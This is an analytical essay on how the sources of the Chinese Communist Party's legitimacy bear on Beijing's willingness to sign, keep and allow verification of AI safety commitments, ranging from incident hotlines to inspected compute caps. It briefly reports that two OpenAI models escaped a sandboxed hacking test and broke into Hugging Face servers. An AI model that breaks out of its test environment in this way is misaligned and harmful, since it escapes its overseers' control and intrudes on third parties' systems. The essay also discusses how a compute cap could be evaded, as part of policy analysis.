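# What the Sources of Chinese Regime Legitimacy Predict about International AI Safety Commitments

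## Performance legitimacy and the kinds of AI promise Beijing could be asked to make

Performance legitimacy is people's acceptance of a government's right to rule because it delivers results, such as growth, safety and order. Scholars use the term most often about the People's Republic of China, where the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 without competitive national elections. If the Party's position does depend on results, that should affect its dealings with other governments, including any promises it makes about artificial intelligence (AI). An AI safety agreement asks a state to accept limits, or at least some openness, in return for a lower risk of accidents, misuse or loss of human control over powerful systems. The limits might protect the results the Party relies on or undermine some of them, and the US-China summits of 2026 gave this question practical importance.

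### Where the Party's claim to rule comes from

Legitimacy is more than popularity. Elizabeth Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, describes it as a "right to rule" in the eyes of the people, who may dislike a policy or a leader and still feel morally obliged to go along. Zeng (2014), a doctoral thesis on how the Party stays in power, uses the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset's definition, under which a system has legitimacy if it can sustain the belief that its institutions are the most appropriate ones for the society. Both the sense of obligation and the belief are hard to observe where people cannot speak freely, and surveys that find strong support for the Party measure something close to legitimacy rather than legitimacy itself. Zeng quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who called the concept "mushy" but still thought it essential for understanding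 the troubles of authoritarian governments.

The German sociologist Max Weber's classic list of sources of legitimacy consists of tradition, charisma (devotion to an exceptional leader) and impersonal law. Perry finds that none fits China. The revolution of 1911 ended the imperial tradition, Mao Zedong's death in 1976 ended charismatic rule, and law has never had authority over China's rulers. Performance is the best-known explanation for why the Party still governs without any of the three.

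The main theorist of performance legitimacy is the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, who separates three pure types of legitimacy in *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026). People accept a state because they share the values it upholds (ideological legitimacy), because it took office through a process they recognise, such as regular competitive elections (procedural legitimacy), or because it provides public goods (performance legitimacy). Zhao folds Weber's tradition and charisma into ideology and adds performance, for which Weber had no category. Real states mix the types, and the mix matters because, as Zhao argues in *合法性的政治* (2017), an earlier Chinese-language book on the same theory, each type gives people different expectations of the state.

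Zhao applied the theory to China in a 2009 article on the Mandate of Heaven, the ancient doctrine that tied a ruler's authority to concern for the people's welfare. *Performance Legitimacy*, an essay in the Yale student magazine The Politic, quotes the article's central claim that this form of legitimacy is "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises". A government's failure to meet a promised growth rate is easier to see than its failure to deliver a communist future, which has no deadline.

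The same essay cites the political scientist Yuchao Zhu, who in 2011 listed these results as economic growth, social stability, competent government and accountability. According to Zhu, the Party first justified its rule by the revolution and Marxism. Both lost their force after Mao, and the Party has since tried to keep its legitimacy by persuading people that its actions are sufficient, appropriate and beneficial, without trying very hard to recover the original justification.

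Nationalist legitimacy is acceptance of a government because it defends the nation's strength, status and sovereignty. The Party claims this kind of legitimacy through its founding story, in which it expelled foreign powers and reunited the country. Perry recounts that Wang Qishan, then the head of the anti-corruption campaign, told foreign visitors in 2015 that the Party's legitimacy came from history and from the people's choice. Wang did not mention growth. Scholars disagree about how much nationalism contributes to the Party's legitimacy. Zhao describes mass-based nationalism in post-Mao China as weakly developed, which is hard to reconcile with the common picture of leaders constrained by an angry patriotic public. Nationalist and performance legitimacy also overlap in practice. A Chinese lead in AI would count as both economic growth and national strength, so a treaty that gave up that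 lead would hurt the Party on both counts.

Ideology and procedure are the weaker sources of legitimacy, though not everyone considers them weak. Zeng argues that growth alone cannot explain the Party's survival and that ideology still justifies one-party rule to the public and holds the elite together. Heike Holbig and Bruce Gilley, in *Reclaiming Legitimacy in China* (2010), likewise saw the leadership moving away from a reliance on growth and nationalism towards ideology and better institutions. On procedure, Zeng credited the Party with thirty years of progress in making the transfer of power orderly. Perry, writing a few years later, saw that progress reversing under Xi Jinping, and in 2018 China's legislature removed the term limits on the presidency. By contrast, the Yale law professor Taisu Zhang, interviewed by Lee in *Xi Jinping's search for legitimacy*, sees Beijing shifting its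 claim from performance towards legality. But legality here means that officials follow rules, not that voters can remove them, and *編後語*, an editors' afterword in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, summarises Zhao as holding that the regime is unwilling to rest its legitimacy on procedure.

Perry objects more fundamentally that approval earned by good outcomes is not legitimacy at all. Weber wanted to know why some governments keep their people's loyalty when outcomes are bad, and a theory based on good outcomes cannot explain that. The objection is partly about terminology, and the term "performance legitimacy" is too well established to drop, but it also has practical implications. If the Party has only instrumental support, a single disaster, including one caused by AI, could be politically dangerous. If it also has loyalty based on history or ideology, it can survive a disaster,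 and fear of one gives it less reason to sign anything.

### Why success is a problem too

Huntington's *The Third Wave* (1991), a study of how dictatorships gave way to democracies, contains the best-known account of why a claim to rule based on results is weak. Huntington called this weakness the performance dilemma. One half of the dilemma concerns failure. Voters in a democracy who are unhappy with the economy can replace the government and keep the system. Citizens under an authoritarian government can't do this, so its failures discredit the system along with the leaders.

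Success can also weaken performance legitimacy, though the reasons are less obvious. A regime that justifies itself by a task loses that justification when it completes the task. Growth also produces an educated middle class that wants things growth does not supply, such as a say in government. According to The Politic, Zhu adds that accountability creates its own problem, because people see a government's mistakes more clearly as it becomes more open, so each further achievement adds less to its legitimacy. Zeng identifies a problem peculiar to communist parties, which undercut their stated reason to exist when they deliver prosperity through quasi-capitalist policies. Chinese scholars know the problem of success well, and Zeng charted how often it came up in their writing on legitimacy between 2008 and 2012.

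AI could become a new source of growth as the old ones slow, which gives Beijing a reason to build quickly. It could also cause a failure that censors could not hide. Under Huntington's argument, a government that depends on results therefore has reason to fear both restraint and haste. The argument does not establish which fear is larger, so it does not predict which way such a government will lean on AI safety.

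The elite is an audience as well as the public. Zeng draws on comparative research to stress that most authoritarian regimes fall through splits in the elite rather than popular revolt. An AI agreement that ordinary people never notice could still affect the Party's hold on power if it set the army or a powerful ministry against the leadership.

### From domestic politics to foreign promises

A theory of legitimacy does not by itself predict whether a state will sign a treaty. In *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace (2021) connect the two. They argue that how an authoritarian state chooses among international rules depends on two domestic features of an issue: its centrality, or how closely it touches the regime's survival, and its heterogeneity, or how far domestic groups disagree about it.

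The first factor is centrality, or how much an issue matters to leaders' hold on power. Leaders who want to stay in power judge a proposed commitment by how it would affect their position at home. If the issue matters little to that position, foreign goodwill or a favour in return may be enough to win a concession. The more their survival depends on the issue, the more a wrong step would damage them at home, until no outside reward can make up for it. Territorial sovereignty, one of the cases in the article, is the clearest example. The Party presents itself as the force that put the country back together, so a Chinese leader who signed away the claim to Taiwan would be undermining the Party's own account of why it rules.

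High centrality means that China's leaders care a great deal about an issue and that outsiders will struggle to move them, but they may still sign international commitments on it. Whether they sign depends on whether the commitment protects the regime or exposes it. In internet governance, another of Weiss and Wallace's cases, control of information is about as central to one-party rule as anything can be. Yet Beijing has energetically promoted international rules on the internet, provided that they affirm each state's control over its own networks. For AI, the crucial question is whether an agreement would protect the regime or expose it, and people disagree about the answer.

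When domestic interests are heterogeneous, by contrast, ministries, provinces and companies want different things. The leadership then has to choose among them or let them fight it out, and its international position may shift as one side or the other gains influence. Foreign governments may find allies inside the country, but decisions are harder to implement because the groups that lost the argument often have to carry them out. In exchange-rate policy, for example, exporters gained from a cheap renminbi and had allies in the commerce ministry, while the central bank saw reasons to let the currency rise. When American pressure for a stronger renminbi grew in the 2000s, the Chinese side was divided, and policy moved in small steps.

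Weiss and Wallace argue that Party rule is in tension with many liberal principles but could coexist with an order based on Westphalian ones, in which states leave each other's internal affairs alone. If they are right, Beijing should find it easier to make a commitment about how China behaves towards other states than one that lets foreigners look inside Chinese institutions, even if both have the same aim.

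Analysts cannot measure an issue's centrality directly. If they infer it from China's refusal to budge, using it to explain that refusal is circular. They need separate evidence, such as what leaders say to domestic audiences, how much they spend and whom they punish. AI is harder still to assess because it covers several issues. What chatbots may say about the Party, how quickly factories automate and who controls a missile are all "AI policy", but they may differ in how central they are and in which groups they divide.

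### Five promises, from cheap to expensive

The five promises below run roughly from the easiest to the hardest to accept for a government that relies on growth, national strength and control. The order depends on drafting, because a vague version of a hard promise can be easier to accept than a strict version of a modest one.

An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, staff the line around the clock, and give the staff enough authority to answer. Neither would have to change its AI systems. The channel would be politically difficult only when used, because a government that claims competence would have to tell a rival that something had gone wrong.

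A pledge of human control over nuclear and major military decisions would require a state to keep a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons and to keep AI from making other major military decisions alone. The depth of the nuclear commitment (how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway) is probably small, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. The commitment on other military decisions could be deeper, because missile defence and drone warfare favour fast decisions. It would also need definitions of "major" and "control" that officers could apply in combat.

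If the two sides exchanged model-testing methods, each would tell the other how it checks for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or deceiving a model's operators. Officials would have to involve the companies and laboratories that do this work and clear the material for release. Sharing these methods carries risks, because a good test of hacking ability contains substantial knowledge about hacking, and a method for finding a model's weaknesses can help its developer build a better model.

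Of the five kinds of promise, shared red lines with self-reporting are the first that could stop a project. The two governments would agree on things that no AI system should do or be able to do, such as copying itself to new computers without permission. Each would then have to turn these red lines into measurable thresholds, make its own developers test against them, halt any system that crossed one, and report to the other side. An honest report would reveal how advanced a state's best systems are, while a ​false one would carry little risk of exposure because the only evidence would come from the state itself.

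A compute cap with inspections would limit the amount of computation that a developer may use to train a model, and would let outsiders check. The quantity is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

To enforce a limit on training computation, a government would need a register of its large data centres and the power to shut down a run. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors would need to establish all four of those numbers. They can count chips on a visit, but for the rest they need operating logs or monitoring devices on the hardware, along with some assurance that the developer has not split the work between a declared site and a secret one. The parties would also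 have to keep revising the limit, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. Of the five promises, this one would be the most demanding for the Party, because it limits a source of growth and strength and lets foreigners measure compliance.

### Signing, carrying out, letting others check

"Would China agree?" could mean whether China would sign a commitment (acceptance), carry it out (compliance), or let others check that it does (verification). The answers can differ for the same promise. A government may sign the human-control pledge and keep it, but refuse to show anyone the software in its command system. It may observe a red line for its own reasons without ever signing a commitment to do so. It may sign a compute cap in good faith, but a province with a half-built data centre may not comply.

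Acceptance, compliance and verification also burden different people in the Chinese system. The top leadership and its diplomats decide whether to accept a commitment, and a signing ceremony can bring status at once. Ministries, local governments and companies have to comply, and the differences among them make compliance harder to achieve. Verification involves the army and the security services, which face a transparency-security trade-off because inspections that reveal cheating may also reveal military or commercial secrets. Outsiders can avoid some of this trade-off through remote detection, which means checking from outside the country's territory. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its cooling plant, but not what the chips inside are computing.

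There are three competing views of how China is likely to act. The first is that a party which promises safety and order has so much to lose from an AI disaster, or from machines it cannot control, that it will be a willing partner. The main rival view is that growth and national strength come first, so Beijing will make promises that require little sacrifice and avoid any that require a lot. Sceptics of both think that legitimacy explains rather little, and that China's security interests, outside pressure and desire for status better explain which commitments it signs, whether it keeps them and what it lets others inspect.

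## The first view: fear of disaster and loss of control makes Beijing a willing partner

People who expect Beijing to cooperate on AI safety argue from the Party's wish to stay in power, which a visible AI disaster could threaten. They don't have to assume any goodwill towards Washington. An attack using AI might cut off a city's water, or someone might engineer an epidemic with a chatbot's help. The public would know to hold the state responsible, and officials could not easily blame anyone else, because the state vets AI products in advance. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, explained in 2025 that a company cannot legally launch a model before filing it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator.

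The Party wants to keep control even when no disaster threatens. It commands the army directly and treats independent churches, trade unions and large private companies as possible rivals. An AI system that pursued its own goals and that no official could switch off would be a new kind of rival. On this reasoning, rules that keep AI under human control help the Party survive, regardless of what Washington does. Similarly, testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons protects people in Shanghai even if no American company runs such a test.

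Beijing can write its own safety rules without a treaty, but supporters of this view argue that it still has reason to want one because accidents cross borders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an isolated test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Chinese law does not bind American laboratories, so an agreement could give Beijing some say over a danger that it cannot regulate.

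The Chinese reaction to that incident complicates the argument. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, presented it as proof that America's market-first policy puts too little emphasis on safety. A disaster that began in California would give the Party someone abroad to blame. The fear of blame is therefore weakest for disasters that start abroad, where a treaty would add most to domestic law. Even then, people without water or power would ask why their own government had not protected them.

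Less dramatic failures can also worry Beijing. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how fear of mass unemployment from AI has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy advisers and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party now also worries about the public's fear itself. This is the clearest example of the results-and-order motive, but it gives little reason for an agreement with Washington, because a pact on dangerous models would not protect jobs.

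### Blame and concealment in the SARS epidemic

The SARS epidemic of 2003 illustrates how blame works in practice. The disease, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in late 2002, and officials there and later in Beijing hid its spread for months. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, an army surgeon, revealed that hospitals in the capital were treating far more SARS patients than the health ministry admitted. The leadership then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and published a much higher case count. It later built an online system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to the central government.

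Supporters of the first view can point out that the leadership eventually treated the epidemic as a threat to its standing, punished senior people and paid for prevention. But it acted only after a doctor had made concealment impossible, and it moved the blame away from the top by dismissing two officials. The centre fears blame but does not always get it, because it can pass it down to officials below.

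### Speeches abroad and documents at home

Many of the official statements that supporters quote appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to agree on limits to advanced AI. Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people need "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Xi, opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems.

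All three were speaking to international audiences, and a government gains from sounding responsible to them whether or not it is worried. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, raised the same doubt about the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, an international statement on AI risks that China signed. The declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials already had another reason to attend the summit: they feared exclusion from global rule-making. The leadership's writing for its own officials is better evidence of what it believes.

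One such text is the decision from the Party's Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting at which top leaders set the direction of economic and social policy for several years. In it they called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan inferred from the clause's placement that they had in mind large threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity and directly after cybersecurity, while the leaders dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. The official commentary was less clear. An explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but no extreme risks, whereas an op-ed in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

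In its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan, the government put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. This is stronger evidence of concern than a speech, because an emergency plan is addressed to the officials who would have to respond. Chinese emergency law also covers prevention and monitoring, so the listing implies more than a promise to respond after an incident. The listing doesn't show how likely the planners think such an incident is, or whether they meant a hacked model or one that had escaped control.

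The wording about human control has meanwhile risen through the hierarchy. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry wrote in a set of non-binding ethical norms that AI should always be under human control. Xi put nearly the same words into the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and used them again in Shanghai in 2026. Scientists probably helped to carry the idea upwards, since, as Sheehan notes, academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States. Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper which argued that an AI able to improve itself would bring catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. By 2024 he was the only scientist who had led the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, in a study session on AI. Yet Gao told the Shanghai conference that year that AI with general human-level abilities was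 still a distant possibility. Leaders who took their views from Gao could therefore accept the danger in principle without considering it urgent.

### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

The most striking domestic text is an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), which *Qiushi* published on 16 November 2026. It begins with familiar dangers: faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military software that leaves commanders less time to think. Qing Yuan then argues that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and perhaps even threaten human survival. The essay adds that these risks spread across borders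 too quickly for any one country to handle, a claim that the case for a treaty depends on.

*Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on threats to human survival to have appeared in such an authoritative outlet. The same post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a shift in policy, and that some Chinese readers take the term for "explosion" (爆发) in the looser sense of a burst. The timing is another reason for doubt, since Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days later and a warning about shared dangers suited the occasion. But *Qiushi*'s website ran the first part again on 27 November, after the meeting, and kept the sentence on human survival, which editors could easily have cut if they regretted it.

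Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. The essay asks for red lines that nobody may cross, but also for each state to be free to regulate in its own way and for industry to have room to experiment. It does not call for slower development. Because rival blocs cannot agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan wants cooperation to start with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. A government that expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would be unlikely to start with these subjects.

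In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for pacing, or slowing, the most advanced AI development, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the argument "fearmongering". This reaction is a poor test of Chinese attitudes to pacing, because Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official attacks dealt overwhelmingly with Amodei's treatment of China and only lightly with pacing itself. They found widespread scepticism about pacing among Chinese technologists and policy advisers, which they distinguish from rejection, and some influential advisers expressed interest in it in conversation.

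Party media also publish arguments for caution. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tells a *People's Daily* commentator that some delay is worth accepting if it establishes a solid basis for safety. The newspaper added that these were not necessarily its own views. The opinions state editors allow are still far from those the leadership holds. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan, interviewed by Thompson (2026), attributes this gap to what each country expects from AI. Americans tend to interpret every incident as part of a story about machines overtaking people, while Xi sees AI mainly as a way to improve many industries, and China's leaders judge new evidence without that story in mind. If so, a few more incidents like the one at Hugging Face could raise their level of concern.

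### Whether *anquan* means safety or censorship

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and officials also use it for the security of the Party's rule. A leader who promises safe AI may therefore be promising censored AI. Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project, argues this partly in reply to Sheehan's view that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are drawing closer.

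Colville's best evidence is a set of standards for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025, effective that November. Developers must guard against 31 listed risks. Some match international practice, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. Each developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that class advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programmes and replied with a stock text about the government's good work. One of the two was from Zhipu AI, which had signed an international pledge on the safety of advanced models the year before.

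The older rules also fit the objection. China's first two AI-specific regulations covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and their "safety/security evaluations" served to stop politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI. The commentary in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French presentation of Chen's text in the journal *Le Grand Continent*, holds that the Party worries mainly about AI's effect on its own political control.

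Supporters of the first view can accept nearly all of this, since a party that fears uncontrolled speech has similar reasons to fear uncontrolled machines. They can add that Chinese officials name dangers unrelated to censorship. In its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC 260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, lists concerns that include help with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves without permission. The Third Plenum's separation of AI safety from online content also suggests that officials are worried about more than censorship. In these texts, *anquan* covers both political control and physical danger, so readers have to check each passage to see which one the officials meant.

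The objection is stronger on enforcement. By late 2025 a Chinese developer had to show that its chatbot would handle thousands of sensitive questions acceptably before the public could use it. No comparably strict rule made the developer test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The regulator had the staff, the filing system and the legal power to add such a test, so the gap reflects priorities more than capacity. Those priorities also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes control and growth as competing aims whose balance has shifted in cycles since 2017, depending on how strong Beijing considers its technology and its economy. Strict domestic rules are thus good evidence that the Party will burden its own companies when it feels threatened, but so far it has felt more threatened by what models might say than by the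 weapons they might help someone build.

If Chinese negotiators offer to exchange methods for testing models, much of what their regulator has developed will be of no use to an American laboratory, and they will not want foreigners to study the rest of the question bank. If an agreement commits both sides to "safe" AI, Beijing could comply through measures that Washington would regard as censorship. Negotiators can avoid this by naming a specific danger, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, and leaving the word *anquan* out of the operative clauses.

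### Prevention or secrecy

An official who expects punishment for an accident has good reason to prevent it, but also to hide it if it happens. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the accident can be hidden, and for AI that varies with the kind of failure. Everyone would notice if an AI failure caused a blackout, but hardly anyone outside a company would notice if a model broke out of a test on the company's own network. Other governments most need to hear about near misses like this because they come before disasters like the blackout.

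OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Zhong Yan promptly used the admission against American regulators. Chinese officials can expect the same treatment if they report such an event to Washington. Before they could report it, the company would have to tell its regulator, and the regulator would have to tell its superiors. Each would be risking a career, as the officials who hid SARS patients had been.

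The leadership has its own reason to want accurate reports from its subordinates, since it can't manage a danger they conceal. After SARS, it built a reporting system to carry information from hospitals to the central government. Fear of disaster is therefore a good reason to expect testing, monitoring and emergency drills inside China, and a fair reason to expect Beijing to sign agreements that require little more. It is a much weaker reason to expect Beijing to admit an incident to a rival before it became public, or to let foreign inspectors look for one.

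## The second view: growth and national strength leave room only for cheap promises

A party that depends on results has to avoid disasters and keep the economy growing, and holders of the second view think the need for growth weighs more. Property drove much of China's growth for two decades, until the market slumped in 2021. Exports have become less dependable too. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months. The leadership wants AI to make up for these weaker sources of growth and to prove that China can match the United States in a technology that both countries consider decisive. Limiting AI would therefore weaken both performance legitimacy and nationalist legitimacy. On this view, Beijing will readily sign AI agreements as long as they leave its developers free to build.

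### AI as the next source of growth

The main evidence for the economic argument is the "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, sent to every province and ministry in August 2025. It aims to add AI to existing activities in six fields, including industry, scientific research and public administration. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, when it expects the AI economy to be "a major growth pole". A combined adoption rate for phones and software agents could mean many things, but provincial officials now have a number to report. The State Council also asked for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, which a compute cap would restrict.

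The Party worked the same priority into the 15th five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, explains in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026) that economic policy must "coordinate" development and security throughout the plan. The commentary *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* describes how Beijing has steadily widened its idea of security to include technology, data, food and energy. Under this wider definition, falling behind in technology is a security threat, so coordinating development with security need not slow growth.

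According to a common Chinese formula, failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (不发展是最大的不安全). *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) covers an article in which Chen made a similar claim, naming foreign suppression of China's cyber technology industry as the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. The formula's word for security, *anquan*, also means "safety", so an official who wants to slow development for the sake of *anquan* will meet colleagues who cite it as a reason not to.

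When reporters asked the foreign ministry in September 2026 about American calls for a slowdown, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China puts equal emphasis on development and security. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo promised better safeguards against loss of control and pointed to a new edition of China's AI safety framework, released the day before. Chen's own call that month for a system to control AI risks had a similar purpose, the technology's "healthy and orderly development", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). These statements give no reason to doubt that Beijing worries about AI, and both views can accept that it does. They disagree about whether Beijing would give up any growth to reduce the risks.

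The economic argument has a gap, however, because AI Plus is mostly about using AI, whereas a compute cap restricts the training of the largest models. A factory can find faults in car parts without one of those models. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University who often talks to officials, emphasizes this difference in *China's AI Strategy*. Di thinks Americans are waiting for AI to become a god, while the Chinese treat it as a skilled old craftsman who improves one trade at a time. If growth comes from thousands of modest applications, Beijing could accept a high cap without losing much growth.

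Cai Cuihong, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, thinks the contrast is less sharp. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, Cai says that valuing applications does not mean giving up the frontier, and that the two countries' approaches are converging. The State Council likewise asked for stronger general-purpose models, on which useful agents depend. A cap could also eventually reach the models that factories use, as the parties lowered it to keep up with better algorithms. The growth argument is therefore strong against a cap that tightens but much weaker against a high, fixed one.

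### Chip controls and the charge of containment

The China Media Project notes that the State Council's first comprehensive AI plan, published in 2017, put China's international standing ahead of both security and the economy. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) connects this attitude with a much older belief that science and technology rescued the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. People who hold that belief are suspicious from the start of a foreign request to hold back a technology.

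American policy has added to the suspicion. In Cai's account, the first Trump administration acted against particular companies. It put the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, for example, on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that American suppliers need a licence to serve. The Biden administration targeted the whole process by which China builds advanced AI. In 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and in 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory that supplies AI chips with data. The second Trump administration, Cai argues, also wants the rest of the world to adopt American models, hardware and standards.

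Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei, in his September essay on pacing, also asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. *Global Times*, a nationalist state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Three days later, the same newspaper published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted Chinese experts who also saw containment in the opposite American position, a refusal to slow down. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said that American companies all want others to slow down while they keep running. If both positions count as containment, almost any American proposal probably would too.

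Less partisan observers also see a difficulty. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, interviewed for *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. An essay from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues that governments now compete over how to define AI risk because nobody can measure it as they can measure a bomb's blast.

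Yet an equal cap would, on paper, hurt the United States more, because American companies have more computing power. Suppose the cap were 10^27 operations, and an American developer had enough computing power for ten times that while its Chinese rival had enough for half. The cap would constrain only the American developer. Beijing could still doubt that the cap favored China, because the American company would keep its existing models and methods and could use its extra chips to run them. The cap would also still apply when China's chip industry caught up.

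It is therefore unclear how far the containment charge is an objection to limits themselves. Sheehan and Zhuang read the official attacks on Amodei as suggesting that Beijing minded the chip controls more than the idea of going slower. If so, an offer to relax some controls could change Beijing's answer. Any American president would find that offer hard to make, since the controls exist to preserve an American lead.

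Inspections touch a different grievance. Chinese schools teach the years between the First Opium War, which began in 1839, and the Party's victory in 1949 as a "century of humiliation". Foreigners in the treaty ports lived outside Chinese law, and a British official, Robert Hart, ran the Chinese customs service for nearly half a century. The Party takes credit for ending all this. Photographs of American inspectors in a data centre in Guizhou would invite comparison with that period, and a rival within the leadership could exploit the comparison even if the public paid little attention. Survey experiments on nationalism offer only indirect evidence of how the public might react. The comparison would be weaker if Chinese inspectors were visiting Texas at the same time, or if an international body did the inspecting.

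### What a strict treaty would ask of Chinese regulators

If Beijing signed a demanding treaty anyway, it might have to accept terms like those in *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI. In its first phase, governments would ban the most powerful models for 20 years, along with AI that improves other AI and systems able to escape the environment they run in. Developers would need a licence for any model above a certain size. Each country's regulator would have "adequate independence from political decision-making" and could shut down training runs or dissolve a company.

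Political economy, the study of how incentives shape what officials and companies do, gives several reasons to expect trouble with this design in China. One is that no Chinese regulator is independent of the Party. When Beijing tried to set up independent regulation of the power sector in the early 2000s, the regulator could not stay independent of the interests around it. Chinese regulators can discipline a powerful company, as they did in 2020 when they stopped the huge stock-market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, days before trading was due to start. But they did so when the political leadership had turned against Ma. An AI regulator surrounded by ministries that want growth might begin by overlooking a slightly oversized training run and later end up hiding a dangerous one.

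Enforcement is also uneven. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2025) describes the work of the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry as "campaign-style", meaning that officials crack down when ordered to from above and then move on. This is a bad way to enforce a compute cap, though it may be good enough for removing illegal apps. A developer could break a cap with one unnoticed training run, or evade it by training pieces of a model below the threshold and joining them afterwards. Local officials who had brought a data centre to their city would have little reason to look closely.

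Even a sincere leadership might change its mind. While China still needs foreign chips and markets, it could lose access to both by breaking a treaty. As its own chip industry improves, it has less to lose, but getting ahead is still attractive.

Civil nuclear power is a partial counterexample. Neither the China Atomic Energy Authority nor the National Nuclear Safety Administration is independent in ControlAI's sense, because both sit within Party-led ministries. But they work alongside International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, and most accounts rate Chinese nuclear regulation a success. Technical competence and outside checks seem to have made up for some of the missing independence. However, there are few reactors, state-owned companies run them, and nuclear inspectors do not limit how much electricity China may generate. An AI regulator enforcing a cap would have to hold back private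 companies that the rest of the government was encouraging. The nuclear precedent therefore makes it reasonable to expect competent safety testing, but not much restraint.

Central control could help enforce a cap, because a leadership that wanted one could press companies through their internal Party committees as well as through the regulator. A treaty could still work despite these weaknesses, but compliance would depend on how much the leadership continued to want the cap. The growth argument gives reasons to expect that it would want the cap less each year.

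### Lost jobs and thriving companies

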